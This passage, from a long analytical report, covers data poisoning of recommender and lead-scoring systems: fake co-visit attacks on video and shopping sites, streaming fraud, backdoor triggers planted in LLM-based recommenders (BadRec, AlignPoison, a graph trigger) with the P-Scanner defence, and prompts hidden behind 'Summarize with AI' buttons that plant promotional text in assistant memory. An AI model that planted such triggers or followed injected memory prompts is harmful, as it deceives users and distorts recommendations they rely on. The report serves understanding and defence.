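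At the time, YouTube reserved up to two places in the list beside each video for personalized suggestions. The researchers picked 100 channels at random from the 2,000 with the most subscribers and tried to promote 25 videos from each. They planted views of related videos in the histories of new accounts, then opened 114 test videos. For all 100 channels, the promoted videos filled both personalized places beside every test video. Real accounts were harder to influence. Of 22 volunteers with long viewing histories, 14 saw a promoted video beside each of the three videos they chose to watch.

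The researchers planted searches on Google. A few well-chosen keywords raised the rank of 44% of pages already on the first screen (the top ten results) and moved 28% of pages from the second and third screens onto the first. The effect wore off after ten minutes or four searches. A second method used 25 keywords to change the user's long-term profile. It raised only 17% of first-screen pages and less than 1% of the others, even though the researchers tried 25 sets of keywords for each page and kept the best one.

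Amazon based part of its homepage on recently viewed products and the latest search, which it stored in the visitor's browser. Planted views and searches put about 78% of 3,200 bestselling products on the homepage. The rate was 5% for gift cards, where Amazon favoured its own, and was generally lower for less popular products.

Most of this is not data poisoning as defined earlier, because the planted actions changed one person's history and not the model. One YouTube test came closer. The researchers uploaded two new videos and asked volunteers to watch one after the other, which produced 65 views of the first and 68 of the second. When the researchers then planted a view of the first video in new accounts, YouTube suggested the second. The volunteers' views had apparently linked the videos in data that all users share, although both videos came from the same channel, which may also have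 helped YouTube connect them.

### Fake co-visits on five sites

Four years later, Yang and Gong, in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, attacked the shared data directly. They targeted lists such as "People who viewed this also viewed", which depend on co-visits, the number of times that people open two items in one session. Amazon had published a method that compares items by cosine similarity, as in the camping shop. YouTube had published a slightly different formula:

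$$s_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij}}{n_i \, n_j}$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of co-visits to videos $i$ and $j$, and $n_i$ and $n_j$ are their total views. Suppose an attacker wants a target video to appear beside another video, called the anchor. The anchor's view count affects all candidates equally, so their ranking depends only on the share of each candidate's views that are co-visits with the anchor. The target needs a higher share than the last video on the anchor's list. If that video has 2,000 views, 100 of them shared with the anchor, its share is 5%. A target with 950 views, none of them shared, needs 51 fake co-visits to overtake it. These bring the target's total to 1,001 views and its share to just over 5%.

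The same formula limits how many anchors an attack can reach. In this model, a video's shares across all anchors can't add up to more than 100%, so a target could exceed a 5% threshold on at most nineteen anchors. An attack can reach hundreds of anchors only if their thresholds are much lower. Yang and Gong treated the choice of anchors as an optimisation problem.

Yang and Gong ran the attack from a single computer for three weeks, trying to promote 20 items and demote 20 others on each site. On YouTube, they limited themselves to about 2,400 fake co-visits every twelve hours, or roughly 100,000 in total. They chose anchor videos with between 500 and 10,000 views, avoiding very popular ones. On average, each promoted video ended up on the recommendation lists of more than 200 anchors, which had over 600,000 views between them. That total counts the anchors' past views and does not measure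 how many people saw the promoted video.

The attack had less reach on the other sites. Promoted restaurants on Yelp appeared on the lists of more than 20 others on average, and promoted LinkedIn profiles gained about 15 appearances. The attack worked on a smaller share of the anchors on eBay than on YouTube, and Yang and Gong attribute this to eBay hiding its view counts. In their simulation, showing view counts only in ranges of 2,000 reduced the attack's reach by about 40%. On Amazon, they could test only slow-selling products, because Amazon replaced a product's view-based list with one based on purchases once the product sold more than about five times within a certain period. An attacker would have to pay for real orders to influence the purchase-based list.

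This is much stronger evidence of poisoning than the 2013 experiments, because the fake visits changed lists that other visitors would see. The demotion results are less certain than the promotion results. Yang and Gong counted a demotion as successful when the target left an anchor's list, and some targets would probably have dropped off without the fake visits.

### Whether the sites closed these weaknesses

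Neither team reports a fix. Xing and colleagues pointed out that a site could block forged requests by requiring each one to carry a site-issued token, but it would then lose the data it collects from its users' activity on other pages. Yang and Gong reported their attack to the companies. They did not know whether it would work on the new deep-learning recommender that Google had described for YouTube's personal suggestions.

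Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Manipulation on Recommender Systems through Web Injection*, studied an attacker who tampers with unencrypted web traffic, for example on public Wi-Fi, so that other people's browsers make the fake visits. To avoid involving real users, they generated the co-visits with their own software. They chose one anchor for each target and checked whether the target joined the anchor's list. After anonymous visits, they checked the list shown to everyone, and after logged-in visits, they checked the list shown to the account that had made them.

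| Site | Pairs tested in each mode | Success for everyone | Success for the visiting account only |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 100 | 7% | 68%, averaged over nine accounts |
| Taobao, a Chinese shopping site | 50 | 30% | 44% |
| 360 App Market, a Chinese app store | 50 | 82% | 88% |
| Yelp | 50 | 0% | 4% |

The 7% on YouTube may reflect improved defences, much more popular anchors, or both. Zhang and colleagues think YouTube probably detected some of the fake visits, and their anchors averaged 2.4 million views. Those on which the attack succeeded averaged about 76,000, still far more than the anchors in the 2017 experiment. Likes and short comments from nine accounts worked better than anonymous visits, and put 15 of 100 targets on lists that everyone could see.

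The Yelp result contrasts more clearly with the 2017 result, although Yang and Gong had used registered accounts and a better way to choose anchors. At most, these findings suggest that by 2019 simple anonymous visits had become a poor way to manipulate Yelp and popular YouTube videos. They don't confirm that any of the companies closed the weakness.

### Fraud for money

Criminal cases are better evidence of the scale of false activity than of its effect on models. In October 2026, a federal judge in New York sentenced Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, to 18 months in prison for music streaming fraud. According to WFAE's *NC man receives 18-month sentence in first-ever music stream fraud case* (2026), Smith used thousands of fake accounts between 2017 and 2024 to play hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs he had uploaded. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire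 fraud and must pay back almost $8.1 million.

*American jailed for commanding 10,000 bots to stream his own AI-generated songs* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) quotes the figures prosecutors used to show the scale of Smith's streaming in April 2023. His accounts played his songs 80.9 million times through YouTube Music family plans that month, while Taylor Swift's entire catalogue received 9.3 million plays through such plans.

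The guilty plea and the forfeiture order leave little doubt about the false streams and the money, but it is only an inference that the streams changed anyone's recommendations. They could have entered the training data of any service that learns from plays and failed to filter them out, but Smith was trying to keep each song inconspicuous. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did this man outstream Taylor Swift on YouTube Music?* quotes a 2018 email in which he wrote, "we need a TON of content with small amounts of Streams". If he had spread the April 2023 plays evenly over 200,000 songs, each would have received only about 400. And if his accounts played only his own songs, they would mainly have linked those songs to each other, much like the fake customers in the camping shop who bought only the water filter.

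Smith could profit from false streams without influencing the recommender. Streaming services pay royalties from a shared pool according to each song's share of plays, so every false stream took money from other musicians. The Music Fights Fraud Alliance, an industry group, described the harm this way in a letter to the court.

In June 2001, Sony Pictures admitted that it had promoted several new films with fabricated critics' quotes, but these fake reviews did not involve a model. Amazon's experience is more relevant to poisoning, because by 2004 the company had found at least twice that its recommender was open to abuse.

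False activity was also on sale. Xing and colleagues found freelance sites selling 40,000 YouTube views for $15 and 10,000 subscribers for $30, so cost alone would not have stopped a small seller. Buyers may have wanted only a higher count on the page, however, rather than to influence recommendations. A bought view also affects a co-visit recommender only if the same visitor opens a suitable second video.

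### Promotional text in assistants' memory

Some companies now try to influence AI assistants through a feature called memory, which saves facts and preferences from one conversation for use in later ones. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies that tried to plant promotional text in this memory. The companies typically hid the prompt behind a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page. Clicking the button opened the visitor's assistant with a request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. One company's prompt promoted a sales platform that scores prospects. Free software for building such buttons was already available. Microsoft's counts include attempts whether or not they worked. Results varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce some earlier cases in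 its own assistant, Copilot.

Microsoft calls this "AI Recommendation Poisoning", but it changes stored context, not training data. The assistant reads a saved memory along with the user's next question, but the model's parameters $\Theta$ stay the same. The text can affect only the user whose memory contains it, who can remove it by deleting the entry, without any retraining. Planted text could become training data if a provider later trained a model on the affected conversations.

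### Backdoors in production models

The live experiments and fraud cases all involved ordinary promotion, demotion or payment. None involved a backdoor, so they don't show whether anyone has planted one in a recommendation or lead-scoring model that a company uses.

An absence of public reports would not settle the question either, because a backdoor need not change the accuracy figures that companies routinely check. A shopper who sees one strange recommendation cannot tell a backdoor from an ordinary mistake. Companies also seldom publish such findings, since that would tell customers that someone had manipulated the rankings and might help other attackers. Smith's fraud produced royalty payments that investigators could trace, but a backdoor that moves one seller's products up a list might leave no comparable record.

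A short calculation shows how little the silence would mean. Let $p$ be the probability, before considering any reports, that a certain group of companies has at least one backdoored model in use. Let $r$ be the probability that the public would have heard about it if so. Ignoring false reports, the probability after hearing nothing is

$$\frac{p(1-r)}{1-pr}$$

If $p$ is 20% and $r$ is 5%, both invented values, a lack of public reports lowers the estimate only from 20% to about 19%. If half of such cases became public, the same lack of reports would lower it to 11%. A lack of reports never raises the estimate, so it is no reason to assume that undiscovered backdoors are common.

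## Hidden triggers in recommendation models

The evidence that a recommender can carry a backdoor comes from laboratory experiments on public data. These experiments used three kinds of trigger: a string in an item's title, a popular product at the end of a customer's history, and an extra account in the network that links users to items.

### How a model learns to follow a string

LLaRA, the LLM-based recommender described earlier, picks a user's next item from a list of candidate titles. *LLaRA* (2023) trains the model to make the title the user actually chose more probable. This training increases the influence of anything in the text that helps identify that title, even a meaningless string.

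BadRec, the attack by Ning and colleagues, takes advantage of this:

1. The attacker inserts a trigger into the titles of several items, so that "Camera" might become "Camera_5v".
2. The attacker invents a small number of users. Each has a history of random clicks or a copy of a real user's history, and each one's next choice is an item with an altered title.
3. The victim trains the model in the ordinary way on the genuine and invented examples together.

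The invented histories give the model no good reason to prefer the altered item. The string is the only thing the poisoned examples reliably share, so the easiest way to fit them is to pick whichever candidate carries it. Suppose the model at first gives the altered title a 5% chance, the same as a random pick from 20 candidates. If we treat the title as a single choice, the training penalty is −ln 0.05, or about 3. Once the model has learned the string and gives the title a 99% chance, the penalty falls to about 0.01.

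In slightly simplified notation, the attacker wants the poisoned model $\mathcal{R}$ to behave as follows when it chooses from a candidate list $C$:

$$\mathcal{R}(C) = \begin{cases} \text{the item it would normally choose}, & \text{if no title in } C \text{ contains } t \\ \text{the item whose title contains } t, & \text{if there is one} \end{cases}$$

Here $t$ is the trigger, and the second line applies to every user and item. An ordinary promotion attack promotes one target item, but a seller who knows $t$ could add it to a product that did not exist when the model was trained. IndirectAD's bridge item is not a trigger in this sense, because the poisoned model promotes the target even when no chosen pattern is present.

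### What BadRec achieved

Ning and colleagues tried three triggers on LLaRA: "U+0D2E", the code for a Malayalam letter; the word "Ethereal"; and the sentence "Dreams dance in moonlight's embrace". They placed each one either at the end of a title or at a random point in it. Poisoned examples made up 1% of the training set. To measure the attack's success, they added the trigger to one randomly chosen title in each test user's candidate list and checked whether the model picked that item. The table gives the range over the six combinations of trigger and position. The hit ratio measures quality and counts only the model's single pick.

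| Data | Hit ratio, clean model | Hit ratio, poisoned model | Attack success, clean model | Attack success, poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LastFM (music) | 47.5% | 46.7–52.1% | 0.8–7.4% | 98.4–100% |
| MovieLens (films) | 41.1% | 43.2–47.4% | 0–1.1% | 95.7–100% |
| Steam (games) | 40.5% | 42.9–47.4% | 1.2–3.0% | 99.4–99.7% |

The triggers had low success rates on the clean model, so they were not attractive in themselves. The percentages appear to leave out answers that matched no candidate, but counting those as failures would lower the worst result only to about 94%.

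Very few fake users may have been enough. If each user's sequence supplies one training example, 1% is about eight fake users on MovieLens, ten on LastFM and a hundred on Steam. On the two smaller data sets, the model would then have learned from at most ten altered titles a rule that works on any title.

The table does not show that poisoning improves a recommender. *LLaRA* reports a hit ratio of 49% on Steam, well above the clean model's 40.5% in this experiment and higher than any poisoned model's. The clean model may have come from a poor training run, in which case it is too weak a baseline to show whether the poison did any harm.

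Ning and colleagues also attacked TALLRec, the yes-or-no recommender. They trained it on 16 examples, one of them poisoned, which is a poisoning rate of 6.25% rather than 1%. They report success rates near 100% in most cases. A model trained on so little data is also a weak recommender. In *TALLRec* (2023), the model trained on 16 examples ranked an item the user liked above one the user disliked 67% of the time for films and 56% for books, where guessing gives 50%.

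An outsider would also need luck to get a record into such a small sample. If 1% of a shop's log is poisoned and the shop draws 16 training examples at random, the chance that at least one is poisoned is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. An employee who picks the examples can include a poisoned one deliberately.

### Why a list of 20 is an easy test

LLaRA's list of 20 candidates contains the item the user chose next and 19 drawn at random from items the user had not chosen. Researchers still use this set-up, for instance in *Structure-Preserving Projection for Mitigating Modality Bias in LLM-Based Sequential Recommendation* (2026). The set-up is reasonable for comparing recommenders, but it gives the attacker a large advantage because the item with the trigger is always on the list.

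A shop with 100,000 products can't fit every title into a language model's input, so a faster model would normally pick the candidates first. If that model doesn't use titles, the trigger has no effect on it. For example, if the faster model puts a seller's camera on the lists of 0.1% of customers, a trigger that works 99% of the time gets the camera recommended to about 0.1% of customers. Without the trigger, a one-in-twenty chance on each list would give 0.005%. That twentyfold gain could be worth paying for, but 99.9% of customers would still never see the camera. On a real list, the camera would also compete with products that suit the customer instead of random ones, though the test results give little reason to think that this would stop the trigger.

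TALLRec's test has a similar gap, because a shop that gets "yes" for 500 products still has to decide which ten to show.

Ning and colleagues held back a tenth of each data set for testing, which is 122 users on LastFM and about 1,190 on Steam. They label their film data as MovieLens-1M, but the film results are all consistent with a test set of 95 users, which is a tenth of the smaller MovieLens-100K used in the LLaRA paper. Even 95 successes out of 95 are strong evidence that the true rate is above 96%, so the backdoor is not in doubt. The claim that ordinary accuracy survives is less certain, because with 122 users the margin of error on a hit ratio of 47.5% is about nine percentage points either way. A real loss of several points could go unnoticed.

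### A trigger in the customer's history

*AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested a conditional attack on a generative recommender, a design that short-video platforms already use on a large scale. The recommender gives each item a code of a few symbols, based on the item's content, and recommends by writing out the next item's code one symbol at a time. It can therefore produce any item in the catalogue instead of choosing from a short candidate list. The attacker cannot change the titles or the codes, so the trigger is a popular item at the end of the user's history.

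The attacker pairs an obscure target item with one of the 20 most popular items, which serves as the trigger, and injects short histories in which the trigger comes directly before the target. In AlignPoison, the attacker also chooses the one or two items before the trigger, by querying the recommender with short histories and keeping those that already lead it to rank the trigger highly. Histories made up of items the recommender often suggests get a larger share of the budget.

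The table shows how many percentage points the attack added to the share of test histories for which the target was in the top ten. Every test history ends with the trigger item. The poisoning rate is the attacker's share of all training histories.

| Data | 1%, random items, no trigger item | 1%, random items, then the trigger item | AlignPoison, 0.5% | AlignPoison, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon industrial supplies | 0.1 | 43.3 | 36.7 | 52.4 |
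| Amazon office products | 0.0 | 33.5 | 21.5 | 33.9 |
| MicroLens (short videos) | 1.3 | 9.8 | 23.2 | 23.0 |

Most of the effect on the Amazon data comes from the pairing. At the 1% rate, choosing the earlier items carefully adds nine points for industrial supplies and almost nothing for office products, though it more than doubles the effect on MicroLens. These gains are well below BadRec's 96–100%, but the comparison understates them because the target has to outrank a whole catalogue. That catalogue is very small for a shop, though, with 3,686 items in the processed Amazon data.

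In one example, a customer had bought cutting oil, an angle gauge and a digital caliper. The caliper was the trigger. The poisoned model ranked the target, a metal clamp, first, while the clean model did not include it in its top 50 suggestions.

Zhang and colleagues describe such conditional attacks as backdoors, but this one is close to ordinary promotion. "After the caliper, suggest the clamp" has the same form as a real buying habit, and as the false links that Yang and Gong created between YouTube videos. Real customers unknowingly trigger it, and the shop can see the result on many caliper buyers' screens. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not prove the extra exposure is limited to histories with the trigger. Ordinary accuracy stayed stable on the Amazon data and fell slightly on MicroLens.

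An established fake-account detector caught between 0% and 1.2% of the injected accounts at a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of real users. This is no better than picking accounts at random.

### One extra user in a graph

*Single-Node Trigger Backdoor Attacks in Graph-Based Recommendation Systems* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on LightGCN, the graph-based recommender mentioned earlier. LightGCN gives every user and item a list of numbers and repeatedly mixes each list with those of its neighbours in the graph, so linking an extra user to an item changes that item's numbers. The trigger is a single extra user linked to all 20 target items.

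The attacker generates the fake user's own numbers by averaging the lists of the 20 target items and passing the result through a small neural network. This network and the recommender train together on a combined loss:

$$L = \alpha L_{trigger} + \beta L_{limit} + \gamma L_{rec}$$

The first term rewards the model for ranking the target items above similar items for a chosen group of users once the fake user is present. The last term is the ordinary recommendation loss. The middle term counters a side effect of the attack. Until the trigger appears, the attack reduces how often the chosen users see the whole category of similar items. On Yelp data, the category's normal exposure was 11.8%. It fell to 6.3% in a backdoored model trained without the middle term and to 10.0% in one trained with it. A shop that tracks exposure by category might notice the larger drop more easily.

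| Data | Chosen users reached | Share of their top ten taken by targets | Quality, clean model | Quality, backdoor without trigger | Quality, trigger present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 100% | 71% | 34.1% | 33.7% | 32.5% |
| Gowalla | 99% | 92% | 53.2% | 51.6% | 50.0% |
| Amazon books | 99% | 87% | 20.1% | 18.5% | 17.1% |
| MovieLens | 100% | 89% | 76.1% | 74.8% | 73.2% |

Li and colleagues say that the attack reduces recommendation quality by about 5%. That is right if they mean percentage points, since the largest loss is 3.3 points, but the relative loss on Amazon books is 15%.

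The quality figures are puzzling. Li and colleagues define them as the share of the top 20 items that the user interacted with. Their MovieLens users have about 22 interactions each, and they set aside a fifth of the data for testing. A perfect recommender would therefore find four or five test items per user and score about 22%, but the reported figure is 76%. The calculation must include interactions from the training data or follow a different formula. The chosen users also lost most of their normal recommendations, so the small average loss makes sense only if they are a small share of the users measured.

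Li and colleagues compare their single fake user with older attacks that add many more. The best of these added fake users equal to 10% of the target group and reached 81% to 87% of the chosen users. But the older attackers only add accounts, while this attacker helps to train the recommender. An ordinary customer could open an account and click on 20 products but could not set the numbers that the model stores for that account, so the results apply only to an insider or an outside trainer.

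### Sellers, insiders and the sale of a trigger

The three attacks require very different kinds of access.

| Attack | What the attacker must control to plant it | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| BadRec | Some titles and some users' choices | Any seller who adds the string to a title |
| AlignPoison | Some users' histories, plus queries to the recommender | Any customer whose latest item is the trigger item |
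| Single-node trigger | The training of the model | Someone who adds the generated user and its links |

A seller who controls only titles lacks the fake users that BadRec also needs. The seller can put a string into the titles of ten products, but real customers decide whether to buy them. Each time a customer passes over one of these products, the training data gains a counterexample to the rule that users choose items with the string. The string might still gain some influence if the seller puts it only on bestsellers, but BadRec's results come from fake users who chose the altered item every time.

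Such a seller may find it easier to manipulate the item's description, which can lead the language model to rank the item higher without any change to the training data. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists this kind of manipulation separately from backdoors.

A seller who also runs fake accounts can both alter product titles and generate the fake activity, without help from inside the company. The fake accounts still face the usual obstacles, and the altered titles must stay in the shop while it collects the data. If all the altered titles belong to one seller, the model might learn to favour that seller's kind of product instead of the string.

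An employee can write the invented examples straight into the training set and avoid the shop's account checks. In Ning and colleagues' resale scenario, the engineer's trigger is "5v". A buyer who has the right to edit a product title can use it without technical skill. The engineer can sell the same string many times because it is not tied to a particular product.

However, each sale makes the string less valuable. BadRec's tests put the trigger on one candidate at a time, and the two-case formula doesn't determine which item wins if two carry it. Suppose candidates are chosen at random and one product in a hundred carries the string. A buyer's product then appears alongside at least one other product with the string on 17% of its lists. If one product in twenty carries it, the figure is 62%. Selling the string widely also leaves the same odd text on products from unrelated sellers, where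 a competitor or an investigator could notice it.

An outside trainer can do everything the employee can, and may never show the poisoned examples to the client. If the trainer delivers only a finished model, the client can check every record in its own database and find nothing wrong.

### P-Scanner

Ning and colleagues also propose a defence, P-Scanner, which uses a language model to check each item's title for triggers in the form of a stray character, word or sentence. The shop removes any flagged item before passing the list to the recommender. The shop can scan titles in advance, so the defence barely slows down recommendations.

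Artificial triggers were inserted into Netflix titles to train the scanner. Some were random pieces of text, and a second language model rewrote others to sound more natural. The two models then trained against each other, and the second learned to produce triggers that the scanner missed. The table shows the attack success rate on LLaRA for each of the three data sets.

| Trigger | No defence | P-Scanner, trigger at the end of the title | P-Scanner, trigger at a random position |
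|---|---|---|---|
| "U+0D2E" | 96–100% | 0% | 0–0.1% |
| The "Dreams dance" sentence | 98–100% | 4–9% | 0% |
| "Ethereal" | 98–100% | 25–52% | 15–30% |

The trigger almost always works when the scanner misses it, so these rates also show roughly how often the scanner misses it. On LastFM, the scanner missed "Ethereal" at the end of a name about half the time. The scanner looks for text that doesn't belong, which is consistent with the differences between triggers. A character code stands out anywhere, while "Braveheart Ethereal" could be a film. The same word in the middle of a title is more likely to break up a phrase, and the scanner caught it more often there.

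A stricter scanner would remove more real products. P-Scanner already lowered LLaRA's hit ratio on ordinary lists by up to nine percentage points, presumably because it sometimes removed the item the user wanted. When Ning and colleagues replaced P-Scanner with a general-purpose language model that lacked its special training, the trigger "Ethereal" at the end of a LastFM name worked 11% of the time, compared with 52% with P-Scanner. But the hit ratio on ordinary lists fell to 17.5%, from 50.8% without a defence.

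Triggers would be harder to detect in online shops than in the film, game and musician data used in these tests, because product titles are full of model numbers, sizes and voltages. The "5v" in the resale example, which Ning and colleagues did not test, would look normal in the title of a USB camera. An attacker can also choose a phrase that is already common. *AutoBackdoor* (2025) describes a language model poisoned to recommend a brand such as McDonald's when a user's request contains the phrase "fast food". That trigger is in the request instead of a product title, but a scanner that looks for odd text could miss a common phrase in either place. AlignPoison and the single-node attack leave titles unchanged, so finding them requires detectors that examine accounts, training records or the model itself.

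## How fraudulent leads teach a model to score them highly

A fake lead raises the scores of later leads only if it is also labeled as a good outcome. A fake click serves as its own label, but a fake form submission has to be labeled separately. If sales staff disqualify the fake lead, it lowers the scores of similar leads.

Suppose a supplier has sent a company 400 leads, of which 20 converted. That 5% rate is below the 10% average for all the company's suppliers. The supplier then adds 40 invented leads. If the outcome label is "accepted by sales" and the sales team accepts all 40, the supplier has 60 good outcomes from 440 leads, or 13.6%, which is above average. If the label is a paid invoice, the fakes lower its rate to 20 in 440, or 4.5%. For simplicity, this example counts the same 20 genuine leads as good under both labels, although a real sales team would accept more leads than ever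 pay.

Write $n$ for the supplier's genuine leads, $k$ for the number of them with a good outcome, $f$ for the fakes, and $q$ for the share of fakes that receive a good label. The supplier's new rate is

$$\frac{k + qf}{n + f}$$

This is higher than the old rate, $k/n$, whenever $q$ is greater than $k/n$, meaning that the fakes get good labels more often than the supplier's genuine leads do. Here, good labels on three of the 40 fakes are enough to raise the supplier's rate, and 25 would lift it above the company's average. The worse a supplier's genuine leads are, the fewer forged outcomes it needs to improve its record.

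The effect on scores is easiest to see in a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to estimate the odds of a good outcome. The supplier's odds were 20 to 380 and are now 60 to 380. If the supplier's name is the only feature, the model triples the odds for every later lead from that supplier, genuine or fake. Models built from decision trees may instead give the higher score to leads that share other features with the fakes, such as an industry and a company size. An attacker who deliberately chose an unusual combination of such features would be planting a trigger.

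Fake leads are much less effective without positive labels. To halve the supplier's 5% conversion rate with leads that never convert, a rival would have to send 400 of them under the supplier's name.

### What it costs to forge an outcome

The table ranks common outcome labels from the cheapest to forge to the most expensive.

| Outcome label | What creates the record | What a false one takes |
|---|---|---|
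| Email click | Marketing software logs a visit to a link | An automatic visit to the link |
| Form fill | The website stores the form | A script, or a worker paid to type |
| Booked meeting | A calendar tool or a salesperson adds an appointment | Little more than a form, if visitors book online; someone to attend, if only completed meetings count |
| Accepted by sales | A salesperson changes the lead's status | Details that survive a quick check, or a careless or complicit employee |
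| Payment | The bank or invoicing system records money | A real purchase, or a fraudulent payment that lasts until someone reverses it |

The order depends on each company's procedures. HomeAdvisor, a US company that sells home-improvement leads to builders and other tradespeople, created an "Instant Booking Lead" whenever a visitor made an appointment through a web application. According to *In the Matter of HomeAdvisor, Inc*, a 2022 complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission, these leads cost 50% more than the company's basic ones. The complaint does not allege that anyone faked bookings, but a booking that a visitor can make alone is hardly more difficult to forge than a form. Sales acceptance can be even easier to forge if the software accepts every lead that nobody rejects within a few days.

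Payment is the safest label in the table, and provenance checks can confirm it against financial records, but it is rare and arrives late. At the 1.5% order rate of Zhang's carmaker, a company with 1,000 leads a month would get 15 positive examples a month. Some sales take far longer than a month. *Law firm claims it paid millions for lousy personal-injury leads* (O'Brien, 2026) describes a New York law firm's complaint that spending $300,000 a month on finding clients has produced only four settlements. Injury claims can take years to settle, so the low number does not prove that the leads were bad, but a model trained only on settlements would have almost no data. Companies therefore have a good reason to use earlier outcomes, which are also the ones that outsiders can forge.

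### Suppliers paid by the lead

A supplier who earns a fee for each lead gains from sending more leads, whether or not they buy anything. Revision Legal, a law firm, describes this incentive in the market for prospective students, and adds that colleges pay more for leads that convert at a higher rate. The higher price discourages suppliers from sending poor leads if the college measures conversion by something they cannot influence. Otherwise, suppliers may find it cheaper to forge outcomes than to find better students.

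Paying only for accepted leads has the same weakness. The label "accepted by sales" then determines both the supplier's pay and what the model learns. At a hypothetical price of $50 per accepted lead, the 40 fakes in the example earn the supplier $2,000 immediately. The improved record may also persuade the buyer to order more.

Resale makes the incentives harder to see. According to the FTC complaint, HomeAdvisor resold leads it bought from affiliates, and its parent company told investors that the quality of such leads depended mostly on factors outside its control. Tradespeople paid for each lead and could not preview it. Their main recourse was to request a credit, which HomeAdvisor granted at its discretion. A buyer's CRM might record all these leads as coming from HomeAdvisor, so a scoring model could not learn that one affiliate's leads were worse than another's.

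The complaint is about exaggerated claims of lead quality, not invented people. HomeAdvisor agreed to pay up to $7.2 million under an order that became final in 2023, according to the FTC.

A New York case involved lead generators that invented responses. In 2017, Broadband for America, a coalition of internet providers and trade groups, paid for a campaign supporting the repeal of net neutrality, the US rules that required providers to treat all internet traffic alike. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reports that the coalition spent $4.2 million and hired six lead generators to recruit supporters with prizes such as gift cards. The campaign led to 8.5 million fake comments to the federal regulator. Two of the companies, LCX and Lead ID, each fabricated responses for 1.5 million people, according to Fox Business' *'Secret campaign' used thousands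 of New Yorkers' identities without consent*. A third, Ifficient, passed on more than 840,000 fake responses from other lead generators.

Fortune (2021) reports that the lead generators copied the names and addresses of real people, which they had already collected, and that one used data that someone had stolen and posted online. Checking that each person existed would not have exposed the fraud, because the false part of the record was the person's agreement to take part. In lead-scoring terms, the records had genuine features with a forged outcome label. The state attorney general criticised the campaign's organisers for ignoring warning signs but found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud.

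In 2023, LCX, Lead ID and Ifficient agreed to pay authorities in New York, Colorado and San Diego a total of $615,000, based on the amounts listed in Insurance Journal (2023). Lead ID's share was $30,000, or two cents for each of its 1.5 million fabricated responses. The case shows that lead suppliers have forged outcomes on a large scale and that customers paid for them. Nobody has reported that a company trained a scoring model on those records.

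It is unclear how common such fraud is. MarTech's *Ad fraud is hitting B2B where it hurts* identifies bot-filled forms and fabricated prospect lists as the two main sources of fake business leads. It also describes some aggregators that earn money from false details typed in by hand, often overseas, but it gives no rates. Mondaq's *DROP* repeats a claim by the chief executive of Anura, which sells fraud detection, that up to 40% of leads are fraudulent. That figure is a ceiling, not an average, and independent figures on automated form traffic are hard to find, so it is a poor basis for estimating how many of a particular company's leads are fake.

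### Clicks that no person made

Automated traffic can corrupt scores even when nobody intends it. Many companies' email security software opens the links in incoming messages to check that they are safe. The sender's marketing software logs each check as a click, so a lead who never read the email appears interested.

MarthaColeman (2025) described this problem in *Bots Impacting Lead Scoring*, a post on a forum for users of Adobe's marketing software. Her company's system gave leads points for opening emails, clicking links and filling in forms, and alerted the sales team when a lead had enough points. Most of the activity seemed to come from security filters and other bots that the software's own bot filter missed, and she worried that sales staff would lose trust in the leads. Other users advised her to stop scoring opens and clicks. One also suggested counting page visits, saying that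 bots leave before a visit registers, but another pointed out that some scanners run the page's tracking code as a normal browser does. The thread describes one company's experience and contains no measurements, although one user said that many earlier threads describe the same problem.

The harm to a predictive model depends on whether clicks are features or labels. A model trained to predict payments can learn that clicks are weak predictors of payment, but a model trained to predict clicks learns to recognise email scanners. Suppose a company emails 1,000 leads. Of these, 600 work for employers without scanners, and 5% of them (30) click. The other 400 work for employers whose scanners open every link, which produces 400 clicks. A model trained on these labels would score the first group near 5% and the second near 100%. It would also treat any feature that correlates with having a scanner,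 such as a large workforce, as a sign of interest.

The same happens less visibly when the label is "qualified by marketing" and the rule for qualifying counts clicks, because the label sounds like a human judgement but a scanner can produce it. None of this is data poisoning as defined earlier, because no attacker intends the errors. An attacker could still benefit from them, since a company used to scanner clicks may not investigate a few hundred more.

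### How calls turn scores into outcomes

Even a label that nobody can forge reflects what the sales team did. Staff call the leads with high scores, and in many businesses a lead that nobody calls can't become a customer. The next model then learns from outcomes that the previous model's scores influenced.

Let $c$ be the share of a supplier's leads that would buy if someone called them, and $s$ the share that the team calls. If uncalled leads never buy, the company records a conversion rate of $s \times c$. Suppose the company discovers the fakes from the supplier with 40 of them, deletes them and switches its label to paid invoices. While the scores were inflated, its staff had called 90% of this supplier's genuine leads but only 40% of a better supplier's.

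| | Would buy if called | Called | Recorded conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier that sent the fakes | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
| Better supplier | 10% | 40% | 4.0% |

The worse supplier still has the advantage, although every remaining record is true. If the next model raises that supplier's scores again, staff will keep calling its leads first. The better supplier's leads are twice as likely to buy, so the advantage lasts as long as staff call the worse supplier's leads more than twice as often. Staff may end it sooner if they notice that the calls are going badly.

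Siegel and Albert, in an INFORMS article, describe the same loop without any fraud. A software company's model picked out a tenth of its leads that converted at 25%, compared with 5% for all leads, which implies that the other nine tenths converted at about 2.8%. The model seemed to have found people nine times as likely to buy as the rest. Siegel and Albert warn that it may only have found the people the sales team already favoured, though the client used it anyway.

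Kumo's set-up addresses part of the problem by leaving out past leads that nobody contacted and scoring new leads as if staff will contact them. In the table above, this would compare 5% with 10% and rank the better supplier first. It works less well if staff call only the most promising of the better supplier's leads, or put more effort into some calls than others. It also does nothing about forged labels on contacted leads.

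A more reliable check is to call a random sample of leads, regardless of score. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a supplier with a 10% rate from one with a 5% rate at the usual significance level, a company would need to call about 430 leads from each. Siegel and Albert doubt that many sales teams would agree to this, since salespeople earn little from calling leads they expect to lose.

### When the labels also buy advertising

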